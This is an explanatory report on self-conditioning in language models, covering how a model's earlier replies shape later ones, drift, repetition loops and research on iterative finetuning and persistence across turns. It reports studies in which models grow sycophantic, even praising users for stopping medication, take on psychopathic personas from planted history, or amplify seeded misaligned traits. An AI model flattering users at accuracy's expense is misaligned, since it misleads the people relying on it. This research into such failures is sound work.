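# Self-conditioning drift: how a language model's own earlier output shapes what it writes next

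## How a model's own words return to it as input

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in small pieces, and each piece becomes part of the input from which it computes the next. Whole replies become input too, because when a user sends a fifth message in a conversation, the model processes the first four exchanges again. The *context* is all the text the model reads before writing the next piece, including instructions, the user's messages and the model's own output. *Self-conditioning* is the influence of a model's earlier output on what it writes next in the same context.

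A model that has made an arithmetic error, flattered the user or taken a gloomy tone may become more likely to do so again because that text is now part of its input. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the term *self-conditioning* for models' tendency to make more mistakes when the context contains their earlier ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses a broader term, *context pollution*, for the spread of reasoning errors, fabrications and stylistic habits from a model's earlier replies into later ones.

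### One token at a time

The pieces are *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given any sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A much simpler procedure then picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product,

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

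in which each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. To the right of the bar, tokens that a person typed and tokens that the model produced a moment ago stand on the same footing.

A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice of each token is. The sampling procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three possible openings of a reply have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0, the procedure always takes the most likely token.

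Only the chosen token enters the context, so chance in sampling can affect everything the model writes afterward. The context doesn't record whether an opening had a probability of 0.1 or 0.99, and later tokens depend only on the context. An unlucky draw in the first sentence therefore stays in the input for the rest of the output. Temperature 0 removes the randomness, but later tokens still depend on earlier text.

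### A chat is one long text

Chat programs show a conversation as separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source library, describes how software takes a list of messages, each with a role (system for standing instructions, user, or assistant), and joins them into one run of tokens, usually with special markers that show where each speaker begins. For many models, the last marker opens the assistant's reply. If the software leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, a clear sign that a chat model is still continuing a text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have developers send the whole conversation as one string with a label before each turn; its newer interface takes a list of messages.

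Earlier replies keep influencing the model because it receives this record again at each turn. It ordinarily has no other memory of the conversation. According to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), an early misreading of what the user wanted can persist even after the user corrects it, because the reply built on that misreading is still in the record.

Text under the assistant label was not necessarily written by the model, because whoever assembles the record can put any text there. Experimenters make heavy use of this. In an *edited history*, they change the model's earlier turns and observe what changes later. In a *prefill*, they write the opening of a reply and the model continues it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends prefilling to developers who want to skip preambles or force a format. Both methods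 give experimenters control over the supposed cause, but they assume that a model responds to planted text as it would to text it had produced. This assumption is less safe when the model would hardly ever have chosen the planted words.

### How far one word of praise can reach

In an invented chat, a user describes a plan to quit a job and open a bakery that sells a single kind of loaf, and asks a model for its opinion. The reply opens with "Brilliant!" and lists the plan's strengths. The user then asks how much of their savings to put into it, and the model answers.

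The opening word "Brilliant" can affect every later token of the first reply, but not the standing instructions or the user's first message, which come before it. If the praise makes the model more likely to list strengths than risks, the resulting list of strengths also enters the context, and it may keep making later text more favorable even if somebody deletes "Brilliant".

The user writes the question about savings, but has already read the praise and may now not ask whether the plan is sound. "Brilliant" can therefore affect every token of the second reply in three ways: directly, through the rest of the first reply, and through a question that a less flattered user would have asked differently. The third falls outside self-conditioning because it depends on the user's reaction.

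Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, designed their experiments to exclude the model's influence on what users write next. They replayed the user's messages from finished conversations exactly as recorded, but replaced the model's earlier replies with the neutral word "Acknowledged". Any change in the final answer therefore came from the replies. However, this method cannot measure how users adapt, which could be a large part of the effect in real use.

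The praise could affect any token that comes after it, but the shift in probabilities may be too small to change a single word of the second reply, particularly if the user's next question is about something unrelated.

### Base, instruction-tuned and thinking models

Developers first train a network on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which produces a *base model*. Further training on text in the form of conversations turns it into an *instruction-tuned model*, which acts as an assistant. We would expect a base model to keep a speaker in character, since the people in its training text mostly stay in character. Experiments have to establish how much of that habit survives the later training, so a result for one kind of model may not hold for the other.

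A *thinking model* is trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens and can shape the answer as any earlier tokens can, but it may not stay in the context after the turn ends. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a multi-step conversation in which the inputs and visible outputs carry over to the next step but the reasoning tokens do not. The context then holds an old conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described similar handling for Claude in 2025, but newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning, so results from one generation may not transfer to the next.

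The newer arrangement also makes experiments harder. On Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic checks whether anyone has altered the conversation that preceded a block of reasoning. If so, the request fails, or the system drops that block and all later ones. An experimenter who edits an old reply and accepts the drop has changed both the reply and the presence of reasoning. For a fair comparison, they would have to remove the reasoning from the unedited version too. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that the check extends to every account for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and that prefills and temperature settings can produce errors on Claude Haiku 5.5.

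Hugging Face points out that prefilling the start of a thinking model's visible answer closes the reasoning block before generation begins. The model then answers without the reasoning it would normally write first.

### Carry-over and drift

Self-conditioning can happen within one sentence, but carry-over and drift happen across turns. *Carry-over* occurs when the model's behaviour in a later turn depends on how it behaved in an earlier turn of the same conversation. *Drift* occurs when average behaviour shifts systematically as a conversation lengthens.

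Carry-over from one reply to the next can occur without drift, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a model praises the user with probability 0.6 if its previous reply contained praise, and with probability 0.4 if it did not. That is a carry-over of 20 percentage points. If half of all first replies contain praise, the share among second replies is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and it stays there in later replies, even though individual conversations differ because of how they began. If only 30% of first replies contain praise, the share drifts up to 46%, then 49%, and levels off at 50%. Real models read the whole history, so their behavior may not level off this way, but a finding of carry-over does not prove that drift will keep growing.

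Drift can also occur without carry-over. A model might become a little more casual with each turn regardless of how its earlier replies sounded.

The term "self-conditioning" has two other meanings. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, use it for steering a model by setting the activity of selected neurons. In diffusion language models, which refine a text over many denoising steps, it means feeding each step's prediction into the next (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*).

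### Other causes that look the same

A model that gets worse or more flattering over twenty turns may be conditioning on its own output, but the context has also grown longer, and models can lose accuracy in long contexts whatever the contents. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers, including none. A decline that remains when every earlier answer is correct suggests an effect of length, while a decline that deepens as the share of errors rises suggests self-conditioning. Li and colleagues controlled for length by repeating their neutral word until each replacement was as long as the original reply.

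Instructions at the start of a conversation may also influence the model less as the conversation gets longer. Its replies then gradually return to its default tone, a change that the earlier replies need not have caused.

The effect of user pressure is harder to distinguish from self-conditioning, because the pressure often rises and falls with the model's own behaviour. If a user objects five times in a row, the model may concede in its fifth reply only because of those objections, even if it had already softened its wording in the second. Experimenters can separate the two effects by holding the user's messages fixed and changing only the model's earlier replies.

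A model's answers can also resemble each other because the questions are similar. Ten hard questions on the same subject will tend to produce a run of errors even if the model answers each in a fresh conversation, and ten requests for feedback from proud amateur poets may well produce a run of compliments. The cleanest way to test whether one answer affects the next is to leave both questions unchanged, replace the first answer, and see whether the second changes.

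These alternatives make transcripts of ordinary conversations weak evidence. A flattering first reply may predict a flattering second one for any of the reasons above. Even a controlled comparison can leave the cause unclear. Laban and colleagues found that models do substantially worse when a task arrives in pieces over several turns than when it arrives all at once. Li and colleagues later pointed out that this result does not show whether the model's own replies contribute to the decline.

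### Training a model on its own output

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout a conversation. In a new chat the praise for the bakery is gone, unless the product copies notes from old chats into new ones. Output can also return through training, when developers collect text that one model wrote and train the next model on it. This changes the weights, so its effects reach every later conversation.

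Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether that loop strengthens a model's tendencies. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They seeded each starting model with one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples. The traits were sycophancy, misalignment, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, and pessimism about NVIDIA's stock. Each model then generated training data for its successor, over several cycles. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplified if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first seeded model's score.

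The traits mostly decayed or stayed level. When the researchers trained on free-form documents, 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. When they trained instruction-tuned models on chat replies, amplification was rare and fragile. In one setup, superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples but almost disappeared with 26. When they repeated some of the amplified chat runs with new random seeds, the trait amplified in 43 of 170 repeats that reused the original seeded model and in 1 of 170 that retrained it. Each cycle normally started again from the original model, so only the data carried the trait forward, and imitation tended to lose some of it.

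The exception was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's replies as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and continued training from the latest model each time. Traits then grew across a wide range of settings. When they restarted every cycle from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. Continuous training alone does not seem to be enough, since traits did not grow when they trained one model on its own documents without restarts. The consistent preference for the newest model's replies seems to be important, and users who reliably reward flattery could supply a similar preference.

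The models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had at most 70 billion parameters, the datasets were small, and twelve questions per trait give a noisy measure. It is still unknown how the loop behaves in a full-scale training pipeline. Amplified models usually became less coherent, which is somewhat reassuring. One model with superstitious and optimistic traits ended up producing mostly lucky emoji. The sycophancy results are less reassuring because, in the chat-reply runs where sycophancy grew, the models stayed superficially fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

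## Why a text predictor tends to continue as it began

Within a conversation, any tendency to repeat a mistake or a mood must come from how the trained network responds to the text in its context. One explanation is that the network learned from documents that mostly keep the same tone and quality throughout. Another is that its training included too little text that it had generated itself. A third is that parts of the network copy earlier text.

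### Documents are usually consistent

A restaurant review with two spelling mistakes in its first line will probably contain a third. Most documents have one author, one tone and one level of care, so the opening helps predict the rest. During training, a network scores better when it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next, and using the opening to predict later text improves that score.

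Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift that an ideal predictor would make. Suppose that gloomy authors wrote 20% of the diaries in a collection, and that 80% of their sentences are gloomy. Ordinary authors wrote the other diaries, and 40% of their sentences are gloomy. Before anyone reads a page, the odds that a diary has a gloomy author are 0.2 to 0.8. Each gloomy sentence is twice as likely to come from a gloomy author, so it doubles the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of one probability divided by the other, and after n sentences they are

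$$\log\frac{P(\text{gloomy author} \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}{P(\text{ordinary author} \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)} = \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(s_i \mid \text{gloomy author})}{P(s_i \mid \text{ordinary author})}.$$

The first term, the prior, is −1.39 in natural logarithms. Each gloomy sentence adds 0.69. Any other sentence subtracts 1.10, because an ordinary author is three times as likely to write one. Two gloomy sentences bring the log-odds to zero, or a 50% chance that the author is gloomy, and four bring the chance to 80%. The probability that the next sentence is gloomy rises from 48% at the start to 60% after two gloomy sentences and 72% after four.

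The same calculation applies to sentences the model sampled itself. A gloomy sentence sampled by chance is not evidence about any author, but a network that has learned to continue documents will still raise the probability of more gloomy text, just as it would if a person had written the sentence.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested whether real models follow a sum of this kind. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, whether various statements were something it would say. Before each question, they placed up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered such questions in character. The five characters were psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Yes fitted the character for half of the statements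 and No for the other half, so a model could not match the character just by repeating its last answer.

They described the log-odds of an in-character answer after N planted exchanges as

$$\text{log-odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where b is the prior, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly further examples lose force. With α at zero, every example would count equally, as in the diary calculation. In practice later examples add less. Take b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, values chosen here for easy arithmetic. The probability of an in-character answer is then 5% with no examples, 27% with four, 50% with nine and 88% with twenty-five. The curve is S-shaped, so a model can seem almost unaffected for several turns and then change quickly.

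The fitted formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the correlation was almost as high for two other models of similar size. Bigelow and colleagues also tried *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity to push it toward a character. Steering added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, so a model steered toward the character needed fewer examples. The formula predicted the number of examples needed to reach 50% with a correlation of 0.97. Very strong steering broke the pattern and left the answers close to chance.

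This is causal evidence that planted assistant turns change later ones, but it is weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation. The held-out data tested steering strengths left out of the fit, but only for characters already included in it, and an S-curve with four adjustable parameters can fit many processes that don't involve inference. The curve was also fitted to averages over many sequences. And because the model would rarely give the planted answers unprompted, the experiment measures how a model continues in character, not how often it would start doing so.

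### An urn that carries over without drifting

In the earlier toy calculation, praise carried over without lasting drift, but each reply depended only on the one before. The average can also stay level when each step depends on the whole history, as an urn of coloured balls illustrates. The urn is not a model of any system.

The urn holds two gloomy balls and one cheerful ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and draws again. The first draw is gloomy with probability 2/3. After a gloomy draw, three of the four balls are gloomy and the probability rises to 3/4. After a cheerful draw it falls to 1/2. The first draw therefore shifts the second by 25 percentage points, which is substantial carry-over, but the average probability of gloom at the second draw is

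$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Averaged across runs, the chance of drawing a gloomy ball stays at 2/3 for every later draw. But individual runs diverge. Each settles toward its own share of gloomy balls, and the early draws have a lasting effect on that share. In the long run, a quarter of the urns hold mostly cheerful balls, while about a fifth hold more than 90% gloomy ones. The average over hundreds of runs would be a flat line, so a study that reports only the average tone at each turn could miss carry-over completely.

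Drift appears when the rule exaggerates the majority. Suppose the chance of each colour is proportional to the square of its count. The first draw is then gloomy with probability 4/5. The second is gloomy with probability 9/10 after a gloomy draw and 1/2 after a cheerful one, which averages to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. For the third draw, the average is 0.83. Eventually, almost every draw is the same colour.

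Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. A predictor that neither drifts nor exaggerates at temperature 1 could therefore start to drift at a lower temperature. In a real model, temperature acts on tokens and not on the tone of whole replies, so the size of any such effect is an open question.

The constant average, which statisticians call the *martingale property*, is a general feature of Bayesian prediction when the order of the data carries no information. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether models that continue from their own samples have this property. In one experiment, they gave each model 50 results from a biased coin and let it generate more. Over the next 25 results, most models kept the average about where a Bayesian predictor would, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over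 100 results, departures from this were more common. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test that used sentences about invented patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

Falck and colleagues point out that small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of leaving the pattern at each step, the chance that it leaves at least once in 100 steps is 63%. The models they tested are now old, and a failed check shows only that the average or the dependence between samples was off, not that an early majority grew. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat a model's long outputs as ideal Bayesian prediction.

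### Too little practice with its own text

During ordinary training, a network predicts each token of a human text from the real tokens before it. In use, it predicts from tokens it chose itself. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues called this mismatch *exposure bias* in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). A network that has only continued human text has had no practice recovering from its own mistakes, so one mistake may lead to others.

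Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. At each position in the training text, the network randomly receives either the true previous token or one that it generated. The share of generated tokens starts low and rises as the network improves. On image captions, this raised BLEU-4, a score for overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Substituting random tokens gave 29.2, so some of the gain may have come from practice with any kind of disruption. Feeding the network only its own tokens from the start gave 11.2, because an untrained network produces little worth learning from.

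Ranzato and colleagues objected that scheduled sampling can train a network to write the wrong word. If the training sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", the next target is still "walk", so the network learns to write the word twice. They instead used reinforcement learning, scoring the whole sequence the network wrote. They started with a normally trained network and gradually let it write more of the sequence. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that search for documents in several steps, where a wrong passage stays in the search query for every later step.

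Researchers disagree about how much damage exposure bias does. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned that if a model's own text harms what follows, replacing it with human text should help. They trained a 16-layer network on Wikipedia articles, gave it openings of 20 to 60 tokens written by either people or the model, and compared the quality of the continuations. On most measures, human openings improved quality by less than half a percent, and the gain grew little or not at all with longer openings. Shuffling the words of the opening did more damage, from 6% to 10%, but the network still produced fairly good text. They called this *self-recovery*.

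Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, concluded instead that errors do accumulate and result in poor text. They also argued that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture this accumulation. Perplexity is normally computed on human text, where the model never continues from its own output.

The disagreement partly reflects what the experiments could detect. A 60-token opening is much shorter than a conversation, and a continuation can overlap well with human writing and still contain a wrong sum. Sinha and colleagues used an arithmetic task with a correct answer at every turn, which makes an accumulating error much easier to see. They describe exposure bias as a similar problem at the level of tokens.

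A more basic limitation is that lack of practice explains why text might get *worse* after a slip but gives no particular reason for it to stay the same in kind. People often write replies that open with "Brilliant!", so a model that has opened this way is continuing a familiar kind of text. Inference about the document therefore gives more reason to expect further praise than exposure bias does.

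### Repetition loops and the heads that copy

Sometimes a model repeats the same sentence until something stops it, because each copy in the context makes another copy more likely. At temperature 0, the model can't leave the loop if the next token of the repeated sentence is the most probable at every step. If the model samples and the chance of another copy is 90%, it leaves the loop after ten rounds on average, though it may take longer if that chance rises with each copy.

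One mechanism that could produce such loops is the *induction head*, a part of the model that copies earlier text. Most language models are *transformers*, networks in which units called *attention heads* draw information from earlier positions in the text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) defines an induction head as an attention head that, when the current token has appeared before, attends to the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. After "Brilliant plan" has appeared once, a second "Brilliant" makes "plan" more likely. To find these heads, researchers give a model a random sequence twice in a row and look for heads that, during the second pass, attend to the token that followed the current one in the first. Using sequences of 128 tokens, researchers found 13 to 15 induction heads in models with 1.7 billion parameters.

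Induction heads also help a model learn from examples in its context. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, who found that the heads appear abruptly early in training and that removing them eliminates most of this ability. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that loops occur when these heads dominate the output and suppress the influence of the others. It also describes a second route to repetition, which appears very early in training and has no dedicated circuit. In this second route, attention collapses onto tokens with little content, such as line breaks, and the loop sustains itself even without a pattern to copy.

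Individual neurons also seem to contribute to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared which layers contain neurons active during repetition and which contain induction heads in three small models. In Gemma-2B the neurons clustered in the same layers as the heads, but the match was looser in the other two models. Sharing a layer is also only correlational evidence of a shared function.

Identifying these circuits does not establish where the tendency comes from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetition in the training text with those based on the trained network, but notes that the two are connected, because the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text governs whether induction heads form.

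In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) trained the small model GPT-2 from scratch on each of three sets of passages and counted how many outputs fell into loops when the model always chose the most likely token. Training on ordinary Wikipedia passages led to loops in 60% of outputs. Training on passages made of unrelated sentences, which repeat common words more often, led to loops in 96%. When neighbouring sentences were unrelated and shared almost no words, the figure was under 2%.

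Guan and Huang also found that GPT-2 learned to repeat before it learned much else. Early in training, at about 90% of positions, it predicted a token that was already in the text, even when a person had written everything before it. If a model predicts too much repetition even after human text, exposure bias cannot be the only cause. Guan and Huang studied only GPT-2, and larger models may differ.

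Copying explains fewer kinds of consistency than inference about the document does. A simple induction head can repeat an earlier phrase, but only when the current token matches an earlier one. It can't alone explain why a model praises a bakery in one reply and a savings plan in the next, using different words each time.

### What assistant training could change

Training as an assistant could weaken the influence of earlier text. In the diary calculation, suppose that further training cuts the prior chance of gloom from 20% to about 0.7%. The starting log-odds drop from −1.39 to −5, and it then takes eight gloomy sentences instead of two before gloom is at least as likely as not. But if each sentence still adds 0.69, enough of them will outweigh the prior. The models that Bigelow and colleagues tested had all gone through assistant training, which tends to suppress the characters in question,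 but they still adopted those characters.

Reinforcement learning could help a model recover from its earlier mistakes, because the model trains on text that it wrote itself. Sinha and colleagues suggest this training as one reason why thinking models did not repeat errors in their experiment, since rewarding correct answers may weaken the tendency to produce the most likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software had removed the earlier reasoning from the context. But reinforcement learning corrects only the faults that the reward penalises. If people give high scores to flattering replies, it won't train the model to recover from its own flattery.

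Instruction tuning could also strengthen carry-over. In example conversations, the assistant usually keeps the same manner from one reply to the next, and the label before each reply marks it as the same speaker's. A predictor that has learned this should treat an earlier assistant turn as better evidence about the next one than a user's message in the same tone. Falck and colleagues mention instruction tuning as a possible reason why GPT-3.5 followed the Bayesian pattern less closely than the largest GPT-3 model, but those models also differ in other ways. Giving a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same edited history is a cleaner test. Researchers have compared the two kinds of model on expressed distress.

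### Testing the explanations

The explanations lead to different expectations about model size, temperature and the source of the earlier text.

| Explanation | Larger model | Lower temperature | Earlier text written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about the document | Shifts after fewer examples | Can turn carry-over into drift | Same effect if content and speaker label match |
| Exposure bias | Smaller effect, as its text comes closer to human text | Unclear: fewer odd tokens, but also less human variety | Less harm than the model's own text |
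| Copying heads | No clear prediction | More loops | Same effect if the words match |

The results on model size favour the inference explanation. Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B took on a character after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models without thinking still made more errors after earlier errors. Exposure bias in its simplest form predicts the reverse, though that explanation could still hold if a history full of wrong answers is just as unfamiliar to a large model as to a small one.

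Temperature affects loops differently from other kinds of carry-over. Guan and Huang's model repeated itself less when it sampled, which they attribute to randomness because sampling didn't improve its use of distant text. In Sinha and colleagues' arithmetic task, accuracy declined over the turns in much the same way at different temperatures. That decline includes the effect of a longer context, so the result doesn't isolate self-conditioning, but it suggests that always choosing the most likely token isn't the only reason errors spread.

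A language model gives the same next-token probabilities after the same tokens, whoever wrote them. Authorship can therefore matter only through the words that different authors choose and how those words are labeled. He et al. found that replacing a model's own words with a person's made almost no difference to the quality of the continuation, which is evidence against a large exposure bias, at least over short passages.

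Planted histories are harder to interpret. Long runs of wrong or psychopathic answers under the assistant label are rare in training text, so exposure bias could explain any later trouble as confusion caused by unfamiliar input. But a confused model should answer erratically, and the models in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment answered in character more reliably as the planted turns accumulated. They did so on statements new to the conversation, with Yes and No each correct half of the time.

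## Whether agreement, refusal and fabrication persist across turns

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and hallucination (here, any wrong answer, invented or not) persist across turns. Their method, History-Echoes, labels each of a model's own replies and counts how often neighbouring replies show the same behaviour, whereas Bigelow and colleagues planted the earlier replies. All three behaviours tended to persist, but these counts are correlational, and the design leaves many other possible causes.

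### Counting what follows what

Simhi and colleagues built conversations from existing collections of questions, two for each behaviour. They used general-knowledge questions for hallucination and mostly harmful requests for refusal. In the sycophancy collections, the user suggests an answer to a general-knowledge question and asks whether the model agrees. In one collection, the user suggests the right answer but claims to be usually wrong, and the sycophantic response is to go along with the user's doubt. In the other, the user suggests a wrong answer and claims expertise, and the sycophantic response is to endorse the answer.

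To keep each conversation on one subject, the researchers ordered the questions by starting with a random one and repeatedly adding the most similar unused question. Each conversation used consecutive questions from this sequence. For every model and collection, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns, using the most likely token at each step. They labelled the replies by searching for matching answers or for phrases such as "I cannot". A manual check of 900 labels found that 6.5% were wrong on average. The main results cover Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-OSS-20B, and Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled.

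Each reply either shows the behaviour (+) or does not (−). Four probabilities then describe how one reply follows another, and together they form a *transition matrix*:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} P(+\mid +) & P(-\mid +) \\ P(+\mid -) & P(-\mid -) \end{pmatrix}$$

The current reply is to the right of each bar and the next reply is to the left. The *trace* is the sum of the two entries on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Because each row adds up to 1, the trace can also be written as

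$$\mathrm{Tr}(T) = P(+\mid +) + P(-\mid -) = 1 + \big[P(+\mid +) - P(+\mid -)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the carry-over from one reply to the next. If the current reply doesn't affect the next, the trace is 1. The earlier toy model, which praised the user 60% of the time after praise and 40% of the time otherwise, has a trace of 1.2.

| Behaviour and collection | Chance of the behaviour after a reply that showed it | After a reply that did not | Trace |
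|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 1.57 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 1.59 |
| Sycophancy, self-doubting user | 55% | 23% | 1.33 |
| Sycophancy, overconfident user | 25% | 11% | 1.14 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 1.12 |

These are averages over the three models. The first column is misleading on its own. On Natural Questions, the models answered wrongly 74% of the time after a hallucination and 62% of the time after a correct answer, so most of the 74% reflects hard questions, although Simhi and colleagues describe it as hallucinations reinforcing later ones. With the overconfident user, sycophancy was more than twice as likely after a sycophantic reply as after any other, but three quarters of sycophantic replies were still followed by a non-sycophantic one.

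The study also tested two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but left out refusal because the companies' services filter some requests. With the self-doubting user, the traces were 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Opus. With the overconfident user, they were 1.05 and 0.99, so there was almost no persistence. For hallucination, both models had traces of 1.10 to 1.14 on Natural Questions and 1.02 to 1.04 on TriviaQA.

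The larger figures for the self-doubting user may be partly due to how replies were labelled. In the main analysis, a reply to this user counted as sycophantic if it contained no affirming word such as "yes" or "correct", even if it stated the right answer. A model that fell into a habit of terse answers could therefore look persistently sycophantic.

### How quickly a difference fades

If each reply depends only on the one before, the effect of the first reply shrinks every turn by the same factor, the trace minus 1. Suppose one SORRY-Bench conversation begins with a refusal and another with an answer. One turn later, the chance of refusal is 90% after the refusal and 33% after the answer, a gap of 0.57. After two turns the chances are 84% and 52%, and after three turns they are 81% and 63%, a gap of about 0.19, or 0.57 cubed. Both approach 77%. With the hallucination traces, the gap is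 below 2 percentage points after two turns.

By this calculation, even strong carry-over soon fades, but it seems to last longer in real conversations. Simhi and colleagues compared an unbroken run of replies showing the behaviour with a run in which only the earliest reply lacked it. Replies from two and three turns back still had an effect, though much less than the latest reply did.

The topic could also explain that longer memory. A run of three refusals may mean that the conversation has reached a topic on which the model nearly always refuses.

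### What similar questions can do on their own

Suppose a model ignores its earlier replies completely. It refuses 90% of requests about weapons and 30% of requests for rude jokes, the two kinds are equally common, and neighbouring requests are always of the same kind. A refusal is three times as likely to have come from a weapons request, so the next request is about weapons with probability 75%, and the chance of another refusal is

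$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75.$$

After an answer, the next request has a 12.5% chance of being about weapons and a 37.5% chance of being refused. The trace is therefore 1.375, even though no reply has influenced any other. If the refusal rates were 95% and 15%, the trace would be 1.65, which is higher than either refusal figure that Simhi and colleagues measured. They deliberately placed similar questions next to each other in their conversations.

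They also ran the experiment with the questions in random order. The average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06, and they concluded that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation. But shuffling also makes neighbouring questions less similar, so the trace would have fallen in the same way if that similarity had produced most of it. Their test with two alternating topics has the same problem, because neighbouring questions come from different topics.

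The persistence that remains after the questions are shuffled is more informative, because neighbouring questions then have little in common. It was largest for sycophancy with the self-doubting user, at 1.12, and almost zero for hallucination.

### The same question after different replies

A better comparison keeps the question fixed. To do this, Simhi and colleagues cut each collection from up to 5,000 questions to 200, so that the same questions came up in many conversations. They kept only the questions that appeared at least once after a reply showing the behaviour and at least once after a reply without it. They ran this test only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

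The last column below, calculated for this report, is the sum of the two probabilities the paper gives for each collection.

| Behaviour and collection | Similar questions in sequence | Shuffled questions | Same question (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, self-doubting user | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
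| Sycophancy, overconfident user | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The two row labels in the original table look swapped. The printed table has Llama staying non-sycophantic after a non-sycophantic reply 24% of the time, and sycophantic after a sycophantic reply 89% of the time, with the overconfident user. The main results give 89% and 25%, respectively. Swapping the labels doesn't change the sums.

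For refusal, the carry-over falls from 57 and 59 percentage points to 17 and 5. For sycophancy it falls much less, from 33 and 14 to 20 and 13. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because one averages three models over large collections and the other covers one model on a small, selected set of questions. Still, similarity between questions would produce this pattern, because refusal depends heavily on the subject of the request and so should lose the most when the question is held fixed. Simhi and colleagues rank refusal as the most persistent behaviour and consider this test consistent with their main results, but on these figures sycophancy seems to persist at least as much.

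Even this test doesn't isolate the effect of the model's reply. A refusal usually follows a dangerous request, and either could make Llama more cautious about the next request. Some similarity could also remain if dangerous questions appear mostly after refusals, unless the averages weight each question equally in both groups. Isolating the reply's effect requires editing the history, as in the experiments with planted arithmetic errors.

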